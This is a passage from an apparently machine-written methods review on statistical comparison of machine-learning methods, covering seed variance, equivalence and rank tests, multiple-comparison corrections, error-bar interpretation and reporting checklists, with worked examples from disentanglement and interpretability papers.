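Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying as many sources of randomness as possible in each trial, including the starting weights, the data sample and the hyperparameter search. Repeating the search in every trial usually takes too much computation. On five deep-learning tasks, they found that an estimate made without repeating the search came closer to the ideal one when they varied more of the other sources, and it used 1/51 of the computation. Adding randomness helps because it lowers the correlation between trials.

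They also prefer repeatedly resampling the data to using a fixed test set, because resampling makes small improvements easier to detect. Dietterich's results are a reason for caution, because resampled test sets overlap and an ordinary t-test on them would exaggerate the evidence about new data.

To decide between two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues propose estimating the probability that A outperforms B in a single run and requiring it to be high enough. If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same SD σ, and the runs are independent, this probability is

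P(A > B) = Φ(gap / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take the example from the previous section, with a gap of 0.01 between the methods and a training SD of 0.08. A thousand seeds per method would usually make this gap significant, but A would win only 54% of single runs. For A to win 75% of the time, the gap would have to be about 0.076.

Setting a threshold for the probability that A beats B addresses the objection that enough seeds make any gap significant, but it does not reduce the number of seeds needed. The simplest estimate of this probability is the share of independent pairs of runs that A wins. If the methods are equal and the threshold is 75%, A will reach it 5% of the time with ten pairs and 19% of the time with five. The estimate therefore needs a confidence interval too. Choosing the threshold also means judging how large an improvement has to be to matter,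 and a small but reliable gain may matter when it has no downside.

### Recent simulations with few seeds

Several recent studies have examined significance tests with two to five runs per method, as many papers report. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between a new training method and its baselines with five seeds, but with fifteen seeds the method differed from every baseline with p < 0.002. A simulation in the same paper helps explain the change. It resampled the five original results for each method, multiplied the baseline's results by 1.5, and applied a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. The test's power was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. These figures are rough, and perhaps too high, because samples drawn from five results cannot include more extreme values.

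Three seeds can also give the wrong sign for a difference between methods. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) compared differences at three chosen seeds with averages over 100 seeds. The three differences often had mixed signs, and several apparent patterns disappeared or reversed over all 100. Even three differences with the same sign are weak evidence, because two equal methods produce them one time in four.

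Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested confidence intervals with simulated classifiers. They used a bootstrap, similar to the multi-bootstrap, that resamples both training runs and test items. When training variation was large, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only 84% of the time with two runs per method, but 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight. Intervals that resampled only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not improve their coverage.

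A nonsignificant difference cannot establish that two methods perform equally well, because a test with little power rarely finds any difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses in advance a margin δ below which a difference does not matter in practice, then tests whether the true difference is above −δ and whether it is below δ. Both results are significant at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

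In their case study, two training methods differed by less than 0.006 and the margin was 0.01. With two runs per method, the equivalence test gave p = 0.33. Simulations showed that an experiment of this size would confirm equivalence only about 3% of the time. For identical methods, the number of runs per method that gives 80% power is approximately

n = 2 × SD² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

With an SD of 0.008, the required number of runs is 11, or 12 after a small-sample correction. But the SD was estimated from only two runs per method, so the 95% interval for the required number is 4 to 3,542. Knopov and Shvai found that planning with an upper confidence bound for the pilot variance, instead of its best estimate, makes the main experiment much less likely to be too small.

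### Many comparisons

All these rates are for a single test. If a paper compares two equally good methods on 17 independent scores and tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%. Scores from the same models are usually correlated, which typically lowers this probability, but it can still be far above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 17 p-values would have to be below 0.05/17 = 0.0029. Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects at least as many differences. For m tests:

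1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. It and all the larger ones count as not significant.

Suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true. Before Holm's procedure makes its first false rejection, it can reject at most the m − m₀ false hypotheses, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/m₀. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true hypotheses to have a p-value at or below 0.05/m₀. The probability of this is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

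In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) gives an example comparing three tuned versions of a decision-tree program with the default version.

| Version | p | Holm threshold | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both settings tuned | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Minimum leaf size tuned | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Pruning confidence tuned | 0.607 | 0.050 | 0.017 |

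Holm's correction finds two significant improvements and Bonferroni's finds one.

With few seeds, a permutation test may be unable to reach significance after correction for multiple scores. Testing 17 scores lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0029, but six paired seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.031, however large the difference. At least ten pairs are needed to get below 0.0029. Choosing one or two main scores before the experiment is therefore sensible.

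### Rank tests across datasets

Demšar's p-values come from tests that treat each dataset as one unit, so researchers first average each method's runs within a dataset. A t-test on these averages has two weaknesses. A gain of 0.02 may mean something different on an easy dataset than on a hard one, and one extreme dataset can dominate the mean.

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two methods. The test ranks the differences between their scores by size, ignoring signs, then adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. In a comparison across 14 datasets, a method with a tuned leaf size had a rank sum of 93, against 12 for the same method with the default size. The difference is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum does not exceed the critical value of 21.

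For more than two methods he recommends the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and asks whether their average ranks differ more than chance would explain. In the example, the average ranks were 1.96 with both settings tuned, 2.00 with leaf size tuned, 2.89 with pruning confidence tuned, and 3.14 for the default. The test found a significant difference somewhere among the four. For k methods and N datasets, the standard error of the difference between two average ranks is

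SE = √[k(k + 1) / (6N)]

which is 0.49 here. The gap between the best and worst versions is 1.18, so z = 2.4 and p = 0.016, as in the table above.

The conclusion depends on which comparisons the researcher planned. Comparing each tuned version with the default takes three tests, two of which were significant. Comparing every pair of versions takes six. The Nemenyi test corrects for all six and requires a gap of 1.25 in average rank, which no pair reached.

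The signed-ranks test needs at least six datasets to reach the 5% level. Few representation-learning studies use many more than that, and their datasets are often related. Locatello and colleagues used eight, and at least three of them show the same simple shapes. A method that does well on one of these will probably do well on the others, so they should not count as independent.

### Objections to p-values

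Critics often object that significance tests encourage yes-or-no thinking. Results with p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 are almost equally strong evidence, yet only the first counts as a finding. Demšar describes an extreme case in which algorithm A beats B on all 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin. A researcher who counted only significant wins would report none, although 1,000 wins in a row are practically impossible by chance.

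One alternative is to report the size of the difference with a confidence interval. For the six paired seeds in the previous section, the difference is 0.03, with an interval from 0.014 to 0.046. Readers can then judge whether the smallest plausible gain would be worth having.

Another alternative is a Bayesian analysis with a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. Knopov and Shvai mention that Benavoli and colleagues adopted this approach in 2017. The analysis starts from a prior, a distribution describing what was plausible before the experiment, and updates it with the data. It then gives the probability that A is better by enough to matter, the probability that B is better by enough to matter, and the probability that the difference is too small to matter.

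With a flat prior and a margin of 0.01, the paired analysis of the six seeds gives a probability of about 99% that A is better than B by more than the margin. If the same scores had come from unrelated models, the probabilities would be roughly 69% that A is better by more than the margin, 17% that B is, and 14% that the difference is negligible. Reporting these three probabilities is more informative than reporting "not significant", because they show that the experiment has not ruled out any of the three outcomes.

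Defenders of testing can reply that researchers still have to decide whether to adopt a method, and that a test limits how often those decisions are wrong in the long run. The Bayesian approach also needs a threshold, such as 95% probability, along with a margin and a prior that others may dispute. Knopov and Shvai note that it does not control the false-positive rate as an equivalence test does, and that it provides no formula for the number of runs. A reader who looks for intervals that exclude zero is also running a test, and with 17 scores faces the same 58% risk.

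None of the alternatives to significance tests corrects a wrong choice of unit of analysis. An interval or Bayesian analysis that counts reruns as independent seeds understates uncertainty as much as a t-test that does the same.

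## What papers report and how to write a result

To check whether a test used the right unit, a reader needs to know the number of runs, what changed between them and what the error bars show. Papers often omit some of this. Few people have counted how often, and none of the counts below covers representation metrics.

### Surveys of practice

Van der Ben and colleagues review earlier work on sparse autoencoders in an appendix that they call a survey of evaluation practices. They sort the known influences on interpretability scores into three groups: the autoencoder and its language model, the choice of example texts, and the models that write and score the descriptions. For example, larger explainers tend to produce higher scores, and smaller scorers give lower ones in detection and fuzzing. The appendix supports the view that these settings matter, but it is a narrative review without a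 defined sample or any counts, so it cannot show how many papers leave them out.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus write in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that most papers on software agents report a score from a single run per task, though they don't give a count. They combined three language models with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the median SD was 1.5 points. With that SD, single runs of two equally good agents would differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time. Detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80% power takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36. These figures cover only the variation from rerunning the same 500 tasks.

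*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, a 2025 audit, examined how 46 papers reported variability. Eighteen (39%) gave no measure of it, 11 gave an SD, and ten printed a "±" without making clear whether it was an SD. Only one gave a confidence interval. For 17 of 21 papers, the audit could not determine how the SD had been calculated. Those 21 are probably the 11 that gave an SD and the ten with an unclear "±".

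*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed evaluations of AI systems used in hiring. Of 28 reports of results, 21 (75%) gave only point estimates. Four gave some measure of variability with every result. One of these four gave confidence intervals, and the other three gave SDs or standard errors together with plots of the distribution.

Both samples are small. Even if the 46 surgical papers were a random sample of their field, the 95% interval for the share with no measure of variability would run from about 26% to 54%. Neither count shows how often the missing information would have changed a conclusion. Reporting in disentanglement or interpretability research may also be better or worse than in these samples.

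### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack a completed checklist. One question asks whether the paper reports suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors who answer "yes" should:

- name the source of variability, such as the data split, the starting weights or a random draw;
- explain how they calculated the bars, for example with a formula or a bootstrap;
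- give the assumptions, such as normally distributed errors;
- make clear whether a bar is an SD or a standard error;
- avoid symmetric bars that run into impossible values.

The copy in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) adds that authors may show bars of one SD or one standard error if they label them. It also advises them not to call a bar twice that length a 96% confidence interval unless they have checked that the errors are normally distributed.

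Authors may also answer "no" and give a reason, such as the cost of more runs. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) answers "no" and explains that its results table gives averages and best results over three seeds. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 SDs above the mean, so a reader can make a very rough estimate of the SD from the gap between the two.

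A "yes" answer can still be incomplete. *Self-Supervised Graph Learning via Spectral Bootstrapping and Laplacian-Based Augmentations* (2025) describes the SD over ten seeds as an indicator of statistical significance, but an SD cannot indicate significance on its own. If two methods' means differ by 0.03 and both have an SD of 0.03, Welch's t is 1.2 with three seeds each, 2.2 with ten and 5.0 with fifty. *Local-Order Auxiliary Losses Can Improve Autoencoder Reconstruction* (2025) gives a better answer, identifying the "±" in a table as the sample SD over training repetitions and the bars in a figure as one SD over parts of the validation data.

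The guidelines for this question do not explicitly call for the number of runs, which is needed to convert a standard deviation into a standard error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, requires at least a confidence interval or another suitable measure of uncertainty. For full credit, developers must also state the number of runs.

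### A checklist for interpretability scores

The Minimum Reporting Checklist from van der Ben and colleagues has five entries: the corpus, the sampling of example texts, the number of independent draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. Authors who used a single draw should acknowledge it as a limitation. The checklist overlaps little with the NeurIPS question.

| Information | NeurIPS statistics question | Minimum Reporting Checklist |
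|---|---|---|
| Source of the variability | Required for a "yes" | Implied for draws |
| Number of runs | Not explicitly requested | Number of draws |
| SD or standard error | Requested | Not requested |
| Calculation and assumptions | Requested | Not requested |
| Data | Covered by another question | Corpus name, size and domain; number of texts and how they were chosen |
| Language models in the metric | Not requested | Explainer name and version |
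| Stability of feature scores | Not requested | Intraclass correlation, overlap of top features, or both |

Neither list includes a null baseline. The interpretability checklist also omits the scorer, even though the appendix describes scorers as a known influence on scores. An author could reasonably fill in both lists and add these two items.

For the stability entry, van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while varying one factor, by default the draw of texts, and computes two numbers. The intraclass correlation should be at least 0.5. The overlap between the top k features of two runs should be at least twice what chance would give. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index and divide by its approximate chance value for N features:

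lift = observed Jaccard index / [k / (2N − k)]

The second threshold is very lenient. The draw experiment on Pythia-160M had 239 features, so the chance value for the top ten is 10/468 = 0.021. A lift of 2 means that only 0.8 of the ten features are shared on average. Detection met this threshold with a lift of 2.1, although its intraclass correlation was only 0.18.

The lift also depends on how many features the experiment included. Two runs that share five of their top ten features have a lift of about 16 with 239 in the experiment and 66 with 1,000. The number of shared features is easier to interpret, so it is worth reporting next to the lift.

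Failing the check is a good reason not to single out individual features, though averages over many features may still be comparable. The check takes fairly little time and compute, with five draws on Pythia requiring about 6,000 calls to a language model and six hours. Comparing only the written descriptions would miss the instability, since their average cosine similarity across draws was 0.89.

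### What a "±" can mean

Course notes from the University of Edinburgh warn that papers sometimes leave unclear whether their error bars show an SD or a standard error. Even correctly labelled bars are easy to misread. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* reports that AI companies very commonly plot bars of one standard error, and that readers may take two bars that don't overlap as proof of a clear winner. When two such bars of equal length just touch, the scores differ by two standard errors. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each score, so z is only 1.4 and p is 0.16. Two 95% intervals that just touch give z = 2.8 and p = 0.006, so requiring them not to overlap is stricter than a test at the 5% level. Reporting an interval for the difference avoids both problems.

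Results from *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) show how much it matters to label what "±" means. Their method trains an autoencoder by exchanging parts of the codes of two images and rewarding mixtures that decode into realistic images. On 3D Shapes, it has a DCI disentanglement score of 0.837 ± 0.105, compared with 0.723 ± 0.013 for DisDiff-VQ, the best of the seven baselines. The table applies Welch's t-test to the gap of 0.114 under three readings of the "±", with the same number of seeds for both methods.

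| Reading of "±" | Standard error of the gap | t | p | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD over ten seeds | 0.033 | 3.4 | 0.008 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| SD over three seeds | 0.061 | 1.9 | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.37 |
| Standard error from ten seeds | 0.106 | 1.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 to 0.35 |

The same printed numbers could therefore be strong evidence for the new method or hardly any. But Jung and colleagues call the figures standard deviations, and their appendix describes ten random seeds for these experiments, so t = 3.4 is the appropriate value.

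The paper does not separately state how many seeds each baseline had, or make clear whether the small SD for DisDiff-VQ came from retraining or from something narrower, such as metric reruns. The number of seeds hardly affects the result, because that SD is so small that t would be above 3.3 even with three seeds. The source of the SD matters more, because if retraining DisDiff-VQ also gave an SD of 0.105, t would fall to 2.4 and p would rise to about 0.03.

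The same DCI result, 0.837 ± 0.105, also appears in two smaller comparisons that the appendix describes as using three seeds. One of them repeats the method's Z-min Variance score too, 0.975 ± 0.059, and this makes it possible to check the number of seeds. Scores with a maximum of 1 and a given mean are most spread out when all but one of them equal 1. For n such scores,

SD ≤ (1 − mean) × √n

With a mean of 0.975, three scores cannot have an SD above 0.043, and an SD of 0.059 requires at least six scores. Dividing the upper bound on the SD by √n gives a maximum standard error of 1 − 0.975 = 0.025 for any number of seeds, so 0.059 cannot be a standard error either. Most likely, the smaller comparison reused the ten-seed result as its reference row.

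Another example from the paper shows why the spread belongs next to the main result. On CLEVRTex, a dataset of textured objects, a small classifier predicts each object's material from its representation. The main table lists an accuracy of 52.2% for the new method, with no "±", just ahead of the two best baselines at 51.6% and 51.5%. In the appendix, the new method's average over three runs is 47.9% with an SD of 4.9 points, which is below both baselines. The baselines have no SDs, so it is unclear which method is best on this task.

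### Error bars on bounded scores

An error bar for 0.975 ± 0.059 runs from 0.916 to 1.034, although no score can exceed 1. The SD may be correct, but a symmetric bar suggests that the scores are spread evenly around 0.975. Ten scores with this mean and SD can't be spread evenly, because at least one of them must be about 0.85 or lower.

If eight seeds score 1.00, one scores 0.93 and one scores 0.82, the mean is 0.975 and the SD is 0.059. Someone who read this as "nearly always between 0.92 and 1" would miss that most seeds were perfect and one was clearly worse. For a user who will train the model only once, the chance of a bad seed may matter more than the average.

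With ten seeds, the simplest fix is to plot all ten scores. A table can give the median (here 1.00) and the range (0.82 to 1.00). Cutting the error bar off at 1 would remove the impossible values but still not show the low score.

A percentile interval from a bootstrap over the seeds shows the uncertainty of the mean and stays within the possible range of scores. For the invented scores, it runs from about 0.94 to 1.00, while the usual t interval runs from 0.93 to 1.02. The bootstrap interval tends to be somewhat too narrow with few seeds. If all ten seeds scored 1.00, it would have zero width, although an eleventh seed could still score lower.

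### A model result

In *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026), the guidance begins with clarifying the question that a comparison should answer. A result should therefore say whether it concerns trained representations or methods, and whether it extends beyond the evaluation pool. Here is an invented example for two methods, scored with Z-min Variance on data with five factors:

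> On this pool of 10,000 labelled images, method A scored higher than method B (0.78 against 0.70; difference 0.08, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.13, Welch's t-test on per-seed averages). We trained each method with 10 seeds and scored every model 5 times, with 800 test votes per run. The SD between seeds was 0.060 for A and 0.055 for B. The SD between reruns of one model was 0.015 for A and 0.016 for B. With shuffled factor labels, both methods scored 0.20.

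The same information fits into a table:

| Method | Seeds × reruns | Pool size | Mean | SD between seeds | SD between reruns | A − B (95% interval) | Null baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 × 5 | 10,000 | 0.78 | 0.060 | 0.015 | 0.08 (0.03 to 0.13) | 0.20 |
| B | 10 × 5 | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.055 | 0.016 | | 0.20 |

The SD between seeds is the SD of the ten per-seed averages. The SD between reruns is the square root of the average within-model variance. Reporting both lets readers see whether more seeds or more reruns would make the result more precise.

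The interval in the example accounts for variation from new training seeds but not from new images. The methods section should add the metric's other settings and the software version. It should also describe how both methods were tuned, because the minimum standard for reproducibility in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* includes applying the same tuning procedure to the baselines.

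Ten seeds may be too expensive. A cheaper version trains three models per method, scores each once, and reruns the metric a few more times on one of them. With so few scores, the paper can simply print them all:

> Method A scored 0.72, 0.78 and 0.84 over three training seeds, and method B scored 0.64, 0.70 and 0.76, on a pool of 10,000 labelled images. The mean difference was 0.08 (95% interval −0.06 to 0.22, Welch's t-test), so we cannot tell from three seeds which method is better. Five repeat evaluations of one trained method A model had an SD of 0.015. The same model scored 0.20 with shuffled factor labels.

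This version needs 6 trained models instead of 20, and 11 metric runs, including one for the null baseline. The difference is the same, but the interval is more than twice as wide. If there is only one model per method, the sentence should compare "the two trained models" instead of the methods.
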